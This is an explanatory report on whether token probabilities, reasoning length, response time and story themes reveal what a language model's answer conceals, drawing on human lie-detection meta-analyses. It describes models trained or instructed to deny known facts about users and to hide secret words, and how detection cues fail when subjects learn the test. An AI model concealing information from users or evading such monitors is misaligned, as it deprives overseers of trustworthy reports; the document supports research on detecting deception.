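# Whether secondary output channels reveal what a language model's text conceals

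## What a secondary channel is and how a cue is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People usually judge its honesty by what the text means. An observer can also measure other outputs of the same run: the probability of each word, the amount of working before the answer, the time taken, the theme and layout of the text and, in some systems, an image. Psychologists have long asked whether a liar's face, voice or hands reveal what the words hide, and researchers now ask a similar question about these other outputs of language models.

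A user asked a model to translate two sentences about a trip to the bakery into French. French marks the speaker's gender in "I went" and "pleased", and the model used the feminine forms, "allée" and "contente". In a separate exchange, the user asked whether the model believed the user was male or female, and it answered that it had no information about this. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained this model to act on the fact that the user is female while denying that it knows this, so the tester knows what the model is concealing. They followed a design from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025).

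This case is easy because the French endings in the translation show the fact. With only the denial to go on, it is much harder to find something in how the model produced it that an honest "I don't know" would lack. A secondary channel would have to supply that difference. A secondary channel is any measurable output of a model other than the meaning of its answer. A cue is a measured feature of such a channel that someone claims differs when the answer conceals something. For instance, the length of a model's reasoning is a channel, and "longer reasoning when it conceals" is a cue.

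### Where the channels arise

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks a token, usually at random but weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. It repeats these steps until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

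Just before the French participle, a model might give "allée" a probability of 0.90 and "allé" 0.08 (the numbers are invented). The reader sees only the token that won. Whoever runs the model can see the whole distribution, and some commercial services return part of it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, treat these probabilities as the model's external, observable signals, and set them against the internal calculations that lead up to them. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product over its tokens:

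P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

An answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Testers mostly work with the logarithm of this number, the log-probability, because it turns the product into a sum, here −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −1.02. A longer answer nearly always has a lower total, so comparing the totals of a long denial and a short admission would mostly measure length. Testers usually correct for this by averaging the log-probability per token.

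Many recent models also work through a problem in reasoning tokens before they answer. The number of these tokens can be visible even when their text is hidden. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) states that, as of September 2026, OpenAI's API withheld the raw reasoning but gave its exact length. Response time is a rougher proxy for the token count. Each token takes a round of calculation, so more tokens take longer, but response time also depends on network delays and whatever else the hardware is doing. Morales and colleagues recorded response time separately from the token count and shuffled the order of their conditions so that a slow period would not affect only one of them.

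Theme arises differently, because a request for a story leaves the model to choose the setting, the names and the plot. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but one model with the secret "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". A model can avoid one word at every step and still make dozens of small choices about the plot, each of which a word in the prompt can slightly influence. Layout works the same way in principle, since line breaks, headings and bullet marks are tokens too.

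Making an image involves choices that text can leave unstated, such as what to put in the background. How much information from the conversation could influence those choices depends on the system. Some language models write a text description and pass it to a separate image generator, so information from the conversation can reach the image only through that description. Others generate the image themselves with access to the full conversation.

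### What counts as concealment

A concealed state is a belief, goal, instruction or piece of information that affects a model's behaviour but that its answer denies or leaves out. In the translation example, the user's gender affected the output, and the model's later answer denied this. "Belief" here means information that influences a model's output consistently across different tasks, and the term implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

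The definition does not require bad intent. Holtzman and West describe a financial assistant whose operator tells it not to mention that the company is short of capital. An assistant that obeys is concealing something, but it is acting properly. Strategic deception is a narrower term, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome.

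Plenty of false or incomplete answers conceal nothing, and a tester who counts them as lies will measure the wrong thing:

- **Error.** The training data contained a mistake, or ended before the event in question, and the model repeats what it has. Smith and colleagues therefore separate known falsehoods, where the model believes one thing and states the opposite, from statements that are merely untrue.
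- **Ignorance.** The model has no usable information, and either declines to answer or makes something up. A fabricated answer may come with odd token probabilities, but they would be a sign of uncertainty.
- **Sincere false belief.** A prompt or further training can change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to talk it out of this. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They read the original setup as one that changed the belief and left nothing to lie about.

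Reflexes are harder to classify. Someone can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Smith and colleagues think such a model is probably just executing a learned response, not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. It may produce the wrong answer without using the correct one, in which case a secondary channel has no hidden answer to reveal. Wrong answers alone don't show whether the model is hiding something, so a tester has to vary the circumstances and see whether the supposedly hidden fact shows up in other tasks, as it did in the French endings.

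Knowledge can also be missing from a model's text for reasons unrelated to hiding. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of three models to tell right answers from wrong ones, then asked the models about 1,700 factual questions and drew 1,000 answers to each. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the 1,000 answers was correct. This failure of generation falls outside the definition because nothing suggests that the unstated answer was influencing what the model wrote.

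Most experiments produce concealment in one of two ways. In instructed lying, the prompt asks for false answers or sets up a role or pressure that produces them. Morales and colleagues, for example, told models to role-play as a liar. In trained concealment, as in the bakery case, training has built the hiding into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the prompt doesn't ask for it. Smith and colleagues object that a model playing a liar may be writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. The objection has force, and instructed lying is an easier test of a cue than trained concealment.

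Researchers also look for concealment in places that this report does not count as secondary channels. The chain of thought, the readable text of the reasoning tokens, sometimes states the hidden fact. In the bakery case, the model wrote there that the user was female and that its answer should deny knowing this. Testers can also ask a follow-up question, such as "did you lie?", and judge the meaning of the reply. If they have access to the activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to pick out dishonest answers. These methods serve as comparisons, because a cue from a secondary channel is of little use if reading the reasoning detects concealment better. The only part of the reasoning that counts as a secondary channel is its length, which can still be used when a provider withholds the text or when the text misstates what drove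 the answer. If a tester asks follow-up questions but scores the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies, the probabilities are a secondary channel and the questions are only a means of obtaining them.

### The leakage hypothesis

The reason to expect these channels to reveal anything goes back to Ekman and Friesen's *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969). They argued that people best control the behavior that others watch. People learn to manage their faces because others look at them, comment on them and hold them responsible for their expressions. They have less reason to monitor their legs and feet, which move slowly, can express little and rarely draw comment. Ekman and Friesen therefore expected a liar to convey the false message through words and face and neglect the rest of the body, which may reveal the truth. They added that the face may also reveal it,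 through expressions too brief for most observers to notice.

Their terms are still useful. Leakage reveals the withheld information itself, while a deception clue reveals only that some deception is going on. For the bakery model, a cue that revealed "female" would be leakage, and one that revealed only that the denial was false would be a deception clue.

The evidence in the 1969 article was thin. Ekman and Friesen showed silent films of psychiatric patients to observers who saw either the head or the body from the neck down. One patient was hiding how upset she still was. Of the 28 observers who saw her body, 82% ticked "tense" and 14% ticked "friendly". Of the 18 who saw her head, 44% ticked "tense" and 50% ticked "friendly". But large majorities of both groups ticked "anxious", which Ekman and Friesen attributed to her crying openly near the end. They conceded that the films did not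 directly test their theory, since they had not compared body with words or checked which movements observers were responding to. They also expected the body to reveal less as people learned what it gave away, because people who pay attention to their feet can keep them still.

For language models, training takes the place of social attention. Developers and the people who rate answers for them look mostly at what an answer says, so training should shape the wording more than it shapes other outputs, which may keep traces of what the wording hides. This is a hypothesis to test, and the analogy is weakest for token probabilities. A face and a foot have separate muscles, but a model's wording is sampled from its token probabilities. Training changes the wording only by changing those probabilities, so those probabilities are trained too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of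 Language Models* (2026) describes post-training, the stage that follows general training on text, as rewarding whole utterances in order to modify the probabilities of single tokens.

Training affects some tokens much more than others. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared versions of a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning (training with rewards) on competition mathematics. One training method left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of token positions, and a stricter method did so at more than 98%. The changes cluster where the model was unsure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), also on mathematics, found that the most uncertain tenth of tokens accounted for 70.3% of the total shift.

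This gives the hypothesis only limited support, because the unevenness is between positions in the text, not between the wording and the other channels. If the choice between admitting and denying something is one of those uncertain points, training has the most effect where a tester would look for a trace. A model solving equations also has nothing to conceal, so neither measurement is direct evidence about denials. Ekman and Friesen's reasoning still implies that a cue should weaken once developers begin to train on the channel that carries it, for instance by rewarding short reasoning.

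### Measuring a cue

A tester collects answers that conceal something and honest answers to comparable questions, measures the same feature in each, and calculates how far apart the two sets of measurements are. Suppose honest answers take 400 reasoning tokens on average and concealing ones take 455, with a standard deviation of 100 in both groups (again invented numbers). The effect size *d* is the difference between the means divided by the common standard deviation, here 55/100 = 0.55.

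The standard deviation used to calculate *d* has to be that of single answers. Morales and colleagues put each question to a model as many as 20 times under each instruction. Averaging such repeats before calculating *d* would remove much of the chance variation and give a larger figure, but the cue would be no better at telling one answer from another.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen concealing answer scores higher on the cue than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of concealing answers caught against the share of honest answers wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. If the cue has a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, *d* fixes the AUROC. The difference between one random draw from each group is then itself normal,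 with a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, counted in units of the common standard deviation. The chance that it exceeds zero is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, gives the same relation in reverse.

A third measure, balanced accuracy, requires a cut-off. It is the average of the share of concealing answers caught and the share of honest answers cleared, and 0.5 is again chance. A test that flags nothing clears every honest answer but catches no concealing ones, so it scores 0.5. Under the same assumptions, the best cut-off lies midway between the two group means and gives a balanced accuracy of Φ(d/2).

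| d | AUROC | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2.1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

With a *d* of 0.55, the honest answer has the longer reasoning in about 35 of every 100 random pairs. Statistical significance is a poor guide to how often a cue fails this way. Morales and colleagues analysed 11,970 answers from one model, 3,990 under each instruction. In a sample that large, a *d* of 0.10 would be more than four standard errors from zero if the answers were independent, but the cue would be barely better than a coin toss on any one pair.

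Real cues often break the assumptions. Reasoning-token counts have a long tail of very high values, so Morales and colleagues took logarithms before analysing them. Taking logarithms changes *d* but not the AUROC, which stays the same under any transformation that preserves order (Smithson, *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve*). The AUROC is also robust to outliers and does not depend on how common concealment is. Rice and Harris (2005), in *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies*, add that *d* strictly applies only to scales with equal steps, which excludes a judge's suspicion score from 0 to 10. When the individual answers are available, it is better to calculate the AUROC from them directly and to use the formula for comparisons with work that reports only *d*.

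Forced-choice accuracy suits channels with no obvious numerical measure, such as theme. A judge sees two texts and must pick one, so chance is 50%. If only one text conceals something and the judge always picks the one that looks more suspicious, the long-run share of correct picks equals the AUROC of that suspicion. Holtzman and West call this task detection. In their discrimination task, both stories have a secret, and the judge, another language model, must say which was written with a given word. They used 15 words, which make 105 pairs; asking about either word and showing the stories in either order gives 420 trials. Some judges favour whichever story comes first, but with both orders included, a judge that always picked the first story would score exactly 50%.

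A score well below chance still carries information. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, judging its own stories, picked correctly in only 41.9% of discrimination trials, and in 8.8% when the writer was told to avoid anything associated with the word. The stories had moved so far from the secret that the judge kept choosing the other text. A tester can reverse the judge's choices to make use of such a score, but must decide to do so from separate data before scoring starts. The format also makes the judge's task easier than in ordinary use, because exactly one of the two texts is always right. The best discrimination score among these models, 79.3% for Meta's Llama 4, therefore does not mean that a reader with a single story would detect a secret four times out of five.

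## How large the cues to human lying are

Psychologists have tested Ekman and Friesen's idea, and many other beliefs about how liars behave, in hundreds of experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign college students to lie or tell the truth about an opinion, a feeling or an event they have witnessed, then count or rate particular behaviours and compare the two groups. These experiments are usually small, so most of the figures people quote come from meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes of many experiments.

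### Looks, voices and movements

The most influential of these is *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003). It took 1,338 effect sizes for 158 cues from 120 independent samples of adults whose behaviour was measured when they lied or told the truth. Some reports said only that a behaviour made no significant difference and gave no figures, and *Cues to Deception* counted these effects as zero. This keeps the average from resting only on significant results, but it also understates any real effect that a report did not quantify.

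Most of the cues turned out to be weak. For the 88 cues with enough estimates to analyse closely, the median *d*, ignoring its sign, was 0.10. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, published in January 2026, still cites the 2003 results as standing, and sums them up as nearly 75% of the cues having no relation to deception. Strictly, that means DePaulo and colleagues could not tell those cues' effects from zero. Here are some of the individual results, where a positive *d* means that liars showed more of the behaviour:

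| Cue | d | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal and vocal immediacy | −0.55 | 7 |
| Pupil dilation | 0.39 | 4 |
| Amount of detail | −0.30 | 24 |
| Nervous or tense appearance | 0.27 | 16 |
| Pitch of voice | 0.21 | 12 |
| Foot and leg movements | −0.09 | 28 |
| Response latency | 0.02 | 32 |
| Eye contact | 0.01 | 32 |

Immediacy is a rating of how direct and personally involved a speaker sounds, and response latency is the pause before an answer. The three cues at the bottom, which researchers have measured most often, barely differ between liars and truth tellers. One of them is eye contact, which people across the world believe liars avoid. Pupil dilation appears to be a much stronger cue, but only four samples support it, so it is hard to know whether it would hold up in other settings. More evidence supports nervousness, but at a *d* of 0.27 a random liar would look more nervous than a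 random truth teller only about 58 times out of 100. An honest person who is afraid of not being believed can also look nervous.

The cues were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, especially when success reflected on who they were and didn't just earn them a reward. They were also stronger when the lies were about transgressions, such as cheating or stealing. This second result is hard to interpret because the liars in these experiments may have done something wrong while the truth tellers have not. Guilt or fear about the act could therefore produce the difference, even if lying itself adds nothing.

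The evidence does not fit Ekman and Friesen's expectation about feet and legs. Across 28 samples, liars moved their feet and legs very slightly less than truth tellers. *Moderators of Nonverbal Indicators of Deception* (Sporer and Schwandt, 2007) examined 11 head and body behaviours and found that only three were reliably linked with lying. Nodding, hand movements, and foot and leg movements all decreased when people lied, so restlessness is a poor cue to lying.

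The other half of their idea, that brief facial expressions reveal concealed emotion, hasn't done better as a practical method. Brennen and Magnussen (2020), in *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, describe an experiment in which people trained to spot such expressions watched videos of real liars in serious cases. They scored below chance, as did people with no training and people with fake training. Brennen and Magnussen conclude that psychologists have found no reliable nonverbal sign of lying and should stop looking for one to use in court. The advice to stop looking is a judgement about usefulness, because a very small average difference between liars and truth-tellers can be real and still not help a court decide whether one witness is lying.

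### What liars leave out

Cues in the content of an account distinguish lies from truths somewhat better than nonverbal cues do. *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* (Deeb, Evans and Vrij, 2023) reports that most research has moved from nonverbal cues to these. The best-known is the amount of detail. Truth tellers usually give more, perhaps because they can remember details that liars have to invent.

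Estimates of the difference in detail between true and false accounts depend on which studies are pooled. DePaulo and colleagues found a *d* of 0.30. A later meta-analysis by Amado and colleagues (2016) found 0.55, which *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) cites as the best figure among the verbal cues that researchers had often examined. Vrij, Palena and colleagues' own meta-analysis of more recent interview experiments gave values from 0.28 to 0.45, depending on whether they counted the first account, a second account or both. At 0.28, detail is about as good a cue as a nervous appearance.

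Detail counts are also hard to use in practice, because some people talk more than others and some events offer more to describe. Vrij and colleagues therefore think nobody can state how many details an honest account of a particular event should contain. Even with a *d* of 0.55, a tester has no cut-off for judging a single interview.

One group of researchers proposed three other features as a partial solution to this problem. Truth tellers reported more complications, which are things that made a situation less simple, such as a friend waiting at the wrong door (*d* = 0.51 to 0.62). Liars gave more common knowledge details, which are things anybody would know about such an event (*d* = 0.40 to 0.46), and more excuses for having little to report (*d* = 0.37 to 0.50). An interviewer can therefore look for signs that should be present in a lie as well as ones that should be missing. These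 features don't remove the difference between talkative and quiet people, however. The same group also published the samples behind all three measures, so independent work would add a good deal.

Overall, people's words reveal their lies at least as much as their body language does, which fits poorly with the idea of leakage. This also limits how much of the research testers of language models can use, because the detail in an account is part of the answer's meaning rather than a secondary channel.

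### Response time in laboratory tasks

The effect of lying on response latency varies greatly with how researchers measure it. The difference was 0.02 in the interview studies that DePaulo and colleagues pooled, and 0.13 in a 1981 meta-analysis. Sporer and Schwandt's *Paraverbal Indicators of Deception* (2006) found 0.18, with results that varied greatly between studies. These effects are all small, but *Lying Takes Time* (2017), by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, found a *d* of 1.26 across 114 studies in which 3,307 participants lied and told the truth at a computer. A correction for probable unpublished studies reduced it to 1.05, which is still one of the largest effects in the field.

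All of these studies compared each person's lies with the same person's truths, in one of four tasks:

- In the **Sheffield Lie Test** (55 studies), a person answers simple questions and the colour of the text determines whether to lie or be honest. Over the whole test, each question gets both kinds of answer.
- In the **Concealed Information Test** (34 studies), a person hides knowledge of something, such as a detail of a staged crime. They see that detail among similar but irrelevant ones and press "no" to all of them, so only the "no" to the real detail is a lie.
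- In the **Differentiation of Deception** task (16 studies), the person lies about one set of items and tells the truth about another.
- In the **autobiographical Implicit Association Test** (9 studies), a person sorts statements with two keys. In one block, the true account of what they did shares a key with other true statements, and in another block it shares a key with false ones. The second block counts as the lie.

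On average, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths. The difference was 180 ms in the Sheffield test and 49 ms in the Concealed Information Test, although their standardised effects were about the same. The association test had the smallest standardised effect, 0.82. No study in the main analysis found that lies were significantly faster. In *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues pooled 21 response-time studies, 11 of them unpublished, and again found that people consistently told the truth faster than they lied. They tested whether a second mental task would increase the difference and found no evidence that it did.

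It would be wrong to set 1.05 beside the 0.02 from interviews and conclude that the effect is fifty times larger. The two numbers are on different scales. DePaulo and colleagues measured differences against the spread of behaviour between people. Suchotzki and colleagues divided the average difference by the spread of the *differences*, that is, by how much the gap between lies and truths varies from one person to the next. People who are slow when they lie are usually also slow when they tell the truth, and this makes the spread of the differences much smaller. If lies and truths have the same standard deviation SD and correlate at *r*, then

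SD of the differences = SD × √(2(1 − r))

When a study did not report the correlation, Suchotzki and colleagues mostly used 0.88, the average from the studies that did. With that value, the spread of the differences is 0.49 of the ordinary spread, so an effect of 1.05 on their scale is about 0.51 on the ordinary one. This conversion is rough because the correlation varied between studies. About 85 people in 100 would be slower on average when lying than when telling the truth. But if one stranger's lies were compared with another stranger's truths, the lies would be slower only about 64 times in 100.

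The Concealed Information Test avoids this problem by using each suspect as their own baseline. An innocent person doesn't recognise the real detail, so they should respond to it no more slowly than to the other details. The tester compares people on the difference between their response times to the real detail and to the others. Suchotzki and colleagues found an effect of 1.30 for this test. If innocent people's differences centre on zero with the same spread as guilty people's, that effect corresponds to an AUROC of 0.82. A separate review they cite also found an average of 0.82, across 981 people. A cue that is poor on its own can therefore be useful when a baseline is available.

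### Why conversation gives a smaller effect

Even 0.51 is far larger than the effect found in interviews, so the change of scale explains only part of the difference. Suchotzki and colleagues point to how the interview studies measured time. Many used a stopwatch, took only a few measurements, and let people answer when they felt ready. None qualified for the newer meta-analysis, which required a computer and at least 20 lies and 20 truths from each person.

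Repetition makes a difference of about a tenth of a second much easier to detect. Suppose a person's lies take 115 ms longer than their truths on average, and the times for both vary with a standard deviation of 200 ms (an invented figure). The difference between one lie and one truth then has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or 283 ms, and the lie is slower only 66% of the time. With 20 of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 63 ms, and the average lie is slower about 97% of the time, though the person's behaviour is the same. An interviewer who asks whether someone took the money gets one answer, and repeating the question twenty times would soon produce rehearsed answers.

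The tasks also make lying harder than it often is in conversation. The true answer is simple and comes to mind at once, and the participant has to hold it back and press the other key. In the Sheffield test, they may also have to switch between lying and honesty from one question to the next. Outside the laboratory, a liar can prepare a story, choose which part to change or talk around the question. Consistent with this, Sporer and Schwandt found that the chance to prepare made the largest difference to response latency. They took this as evidence that the delay comes from mental effort rather than emotion.

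The effect appears even when people aren't told to hurry. Studies that gave this instruction had an average effect of 1.29, against 0.97 for those that didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. Adding more trials made no clear difference either, but every study had at least 20 of each kind, so this comparison cannot show what happens with one or two. No one has randomly assigned the same people and the same lies to interviews or computer tasks on the scale of these meta-analyses. The explanation is good, but it comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways.

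Some evidence suggests that the direction of the effect can also change. In a more realistic setting, Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) found that people answered *faster* on questions they had to lie about, while a control group who could answer honestly took equally long on all the questions. A tester who had learned from the computer tasks to treat slow answers as suspicious would have done worse by applying that rule here.

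The gap in response time between lies and honest answers shrank most when people deliberately tried to beat the test. Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 17 studies whose participants had learned how the test worked or what to do about it. In some, people slowed their honest answers, which is easy and removes the gap just as effectively as speeding up the lies. The average effect fell to 0.13 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.43), which is not distinguishable from zero. About half of these studies used the association test, which may be the easiest to fake because the honest and dishonest pairings come in separate blocks, so the effect might be larger in the others.

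Simply asking people to lie as convincingly as possible reduced the effect far less, and it remained large. Participants needed to know what the test measured before they could defeat it. DePaulo and colleagues found that motivation had the opposite effect in interviews, where motivated liars gave more away. Motivation may help people concentrate on a short task with a clear right response but make them tense when somebody is watching.

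### How well people judge lies

Untrained people are poor at telling lies from truths, even though watching the whole performance might let them combine the weak cues from each behaviour. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had no training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, correctly identifying 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

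*Accuracy of deception judgments* also gives a *d* of about 0.40, but this *d* measures how far the average judge's 54% is above chance, relative to how much judges differ from one another, whereas *d* has so far meant the distance between lies and truths. We can estimate that distance from the judges' success rates on lies and on truths, if their suspicion is normally distributed with equal spread for both. It is about 0.20, or an AUROC of 0.56. Judges who see a face, hear a voice and follow a story do slightly better than the median single cue, but worse than they would by counting details.

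The 54% also depends on the mix of statements. Experimenters nearly always use equal numbers of lies and truths, and people lean towards believing what they hear. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) focuses on this bias and the even split. It reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory, according to which people believe others unless something prompts them to doubt. Judges correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. At those rates, they would be right about 60% of the time if one statement in ten were a lie and 48% of the time if nine in ten were, with no change in their ability to tell lies from truths. In the first case, someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time.

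Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies covering 16,537 participants and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. Confidence, age, education and experience had no significant relation to accuracy. The result for confidence is troubling because a confident police officer is likely to persuade other people.

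Bond and DePaulo later looked at whether a few people might be unusually good at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best scores reached about 75%, no higher than the best that guessing alone would produce among so many people. On a test with 20 statements, for example, someone who tosses a coin for each has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, so around 20 of 1,000 such people would score 75% or higher. A high scorer would have to repeat the score on new statements to show real talent.

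### Whether judges use the wrong cues

People may perform this poorly because they pay attention to the wrong things, as the common belief about eye contact suggests. In that case, training could help them. Or they may already rely on roughly the right behaviours, but those behaviours don't differ enough between liars and truth tellers.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, separated these explanations with the lens model, a framework that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for judgements about things people cannot observe directly. A judge cannot see whether a statement is a lie, only behaviour that may be related to it. The behaviour is the lens. One can measure how it relates to the truth on one side and to the judge's opinion on the other. Leaving out a term for information that the measured cues miss, the model gives

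accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here accuracy is the correlation between judgements and the truth. Rₑ measures how well the best combination of cues predicts actual lying, and Rₛ measures how well the cues predict the judge's opinion. G is the correlation between those two predictions, so it is high when the judge weighs the cues in about the right way. With invented values of 0.95 for G, 0.3 for Rₑ and 0.7 for Rₛ, accuracy is 0.20. Training the judge to weigh the cues perfectly would raise G to 1, but accuracy to only 0.21. If liars differed enough from truth-tellers to double Rₑ, accuracy would rise to 0.40.

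Hartwig and Bond carried out four meta-analyses to find out which case applies to real judges. The first, with 66 cues and 153 samples, examined which cues correlate with judging that someone is lying. People tended to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). The correlation with eye contact was only −0.15. So although people report looking for averted eyes, their judgements correlate more strongly with other cues.

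For the next two analyses, *Why do lie-catchers fail?* reports correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 between cues to perceived lying and cues to actual lying. This agreement is considerable, but people could still be relying on some wrong cues. The fourth analysis provides stronger evidence. It fitted the lens model itself and found that the predictions of actual and perceived lying matched very closely. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and fail mainly because the cues are weak.

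The analysis covers only the 66 behaviours that researchers had measured, so a strong cue could be missing from it. But the judges in Bond and DePaulo's data were not limited to a list. They could observe the speaker in person or on a recording and still reached only 54% accuracy, so if researchers overlooked a strong cue, the judges did too. An instrument might detect a cue that people cannot perceive, which is why the response-time tasks are of interest, but teaching people to look for a better set of visible behaviours looks unpromising. Hartwig and Bond instead recommend increasing the difference between liars and truth tellers, for instance through the questions an interviewer asks.

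### What to expect of an untested cue

The median of 0.10 is a sensible starting estimate for an untested cue. It may be too high, since *Lessons From Pinocchio* argues that publication bias and small samples may have greatly inflated many of the estimates. A good explanation for why a cue should work doesn't justify expecting a much larger effect, because restless feet and averted eyes had good explanations too, and their effects turned out to be near zero. The direction of an effect is also uncertain, as liars' stiller legs and the faster lies found by Mapala and colleagues show.

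Cues to lying may not be the same size in language models as in people. A model has no face to control and no fear of the interviewer. But a tester can ask it the same question hundreds of times and measure each run exactly, which is closer to the computer tasks than to an interview. A well-controlled experiment could therefore well find a large, real effect. However, if that experiment compares many lies with many matched honest answers from the same model, someone who has only one answer and no honest version to compare it with should expect the cue to be much less useful.

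## Why the human findings are disputed and what they require of a test

Psychologists broadly agree that most single cues to lying are weak. They disagree about whether the small effects found by pooling studies are real, and about whether averaging hides stronger cues that appear when a lie matters or when an observer combines several behaviours. Most of these disputes are about method, and someone testing a language model can make the same mistakes.

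### How small studies inflate an effect

Suppose a researcher compares 20 liars with 20 truth tellers. In groups this small, the observed *d* varies between repeats of the experiment with a standard deviation of about 0.32, purely because different people take part. A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the test statistic *t* exceeds 2.02. With *n* people in each group, *d* = *t* × √(2/n), so the smallest significant effect is

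d = 2.02 × √(2/20) = 0.64

If the true effect is 0.10, a significant result in the right direction must overstate it more than sixfold. Only about 6 in 100 such experiments would produce a significant result, and roughly one in five of those results would be in the wrong direction.

How much harm this does depends on which experiments are published. Suppose, for illustration, that journals publish every significant result in the expected direction but only one in ten of the rest. The published experiments on this cue would then average about 0.31, three times the true effect, and published experiments on a cue with no effect would average about 0.14. Adding more studies selected in the same way would make these averages more precise but no more accurate.

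Luke's *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) used Monte Carlo simulations to test how far such problems could explain the published cues. In these simulations, the researcher sets a true effect, and a computer generates many imaginary experiments and discards some of the non-significant ones. The researcher then compares the rest with the real literature. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, report that a slight bias towards publishing significant findings could produce a literature that looks the same as the real one, even if no cue helped people to spot lies.

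Luke also blamed the small number of estimates behind many cues. If a cue has no effect, its average *d* across four experiments of the size above still has a standard deviation of 0.16. For 88 such cues, the median *d*, ignoring the sign, would be about 0.11. DePaulo and colleagues' median for 88 cues was 0.10. The match is partly luck, because their cues had anywhere from 3 to 49 estimates and they counted unreported null results as zero. Even so, a median of 0.10 is no evidence that the typical cue works.

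Luke concluded that the literature cannot show whether any given effect is real or a false positive. This is a weaker claim than that every effect is zero, and it does not apply equally to all effects. The response-time difference in computer tasks, based on 114 studies, is much better supported than pupil dilation, based on four samples.

### Cues that fade or change direction

The reported effects have shrunk as evidence has accumulated, as we would expect if chance and selective publication produced many of the early findings. In *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, Levine (2018) compares the main meta-analyses and finds that the effect for pitch of voice fell from 2.26 in 1981 to 0.21 in 2003 and 0.18 in 2006. The effect for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39. In 1985, a carefully designed experiment by deTurck and Miller found six cues with effects from 0.72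 to 1.18, including hand gestures, response latency and message length. By 2003, the pooled effects for those three were 0.00, 0.02 and −0.03.

Bond, Levine and Hartwig documented this pattern, known as the decline effect, in 2015. It also appears across cues at a single point in time, with the most studied cues having the smallest effects. This second pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because averages from few studies are noisier and so tend to be larger in absolute size even when nothing has declined. The decline in the same cue's effect over several decades is harder to dismiss.

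However, a later meta-analysis doesn't always use more evidence. Lying had no effect on hand movements in the 2003 meta-analysis, which covered 29 studies and 951 people, but it had a clear effect of 0.38 in the 2007 one, which covered 5 studies and 308 people. Levine thinks the 2007 meta-analysis probably had stricter rules for including studies. Those rules may have removed poor experiments, but five studies are little evidence for the claim that liars keep their hands still.

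Individual experiments still report strong cues. Levine describes a second meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, from 2014, that measured how well all the cues in an experiment together predicted who was lying. Across 144 such predictions, the average multiple correlation was 0.52, enough to classify 67.9% of statements correctly. The single best cue in each experiment accounted for most of this predictive power, with an average correlation of 0.43, equivalent to a *d* of 0.95. But no cue has an effect close to that size when researchers pool all the experiments that measured it.

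Chance explains some of this contradiction. The best cue differs from one experiment to the next. If a researcher measures ten unrelated and worthless cues in 20 liars and 20 truth tellers, the strongest will typically have a *d* of about 0.6 by chance. Choosing that cue after seeing the results and reporting its effect is a form of overfitting, which means fitting a model to accidental features of one set of data.

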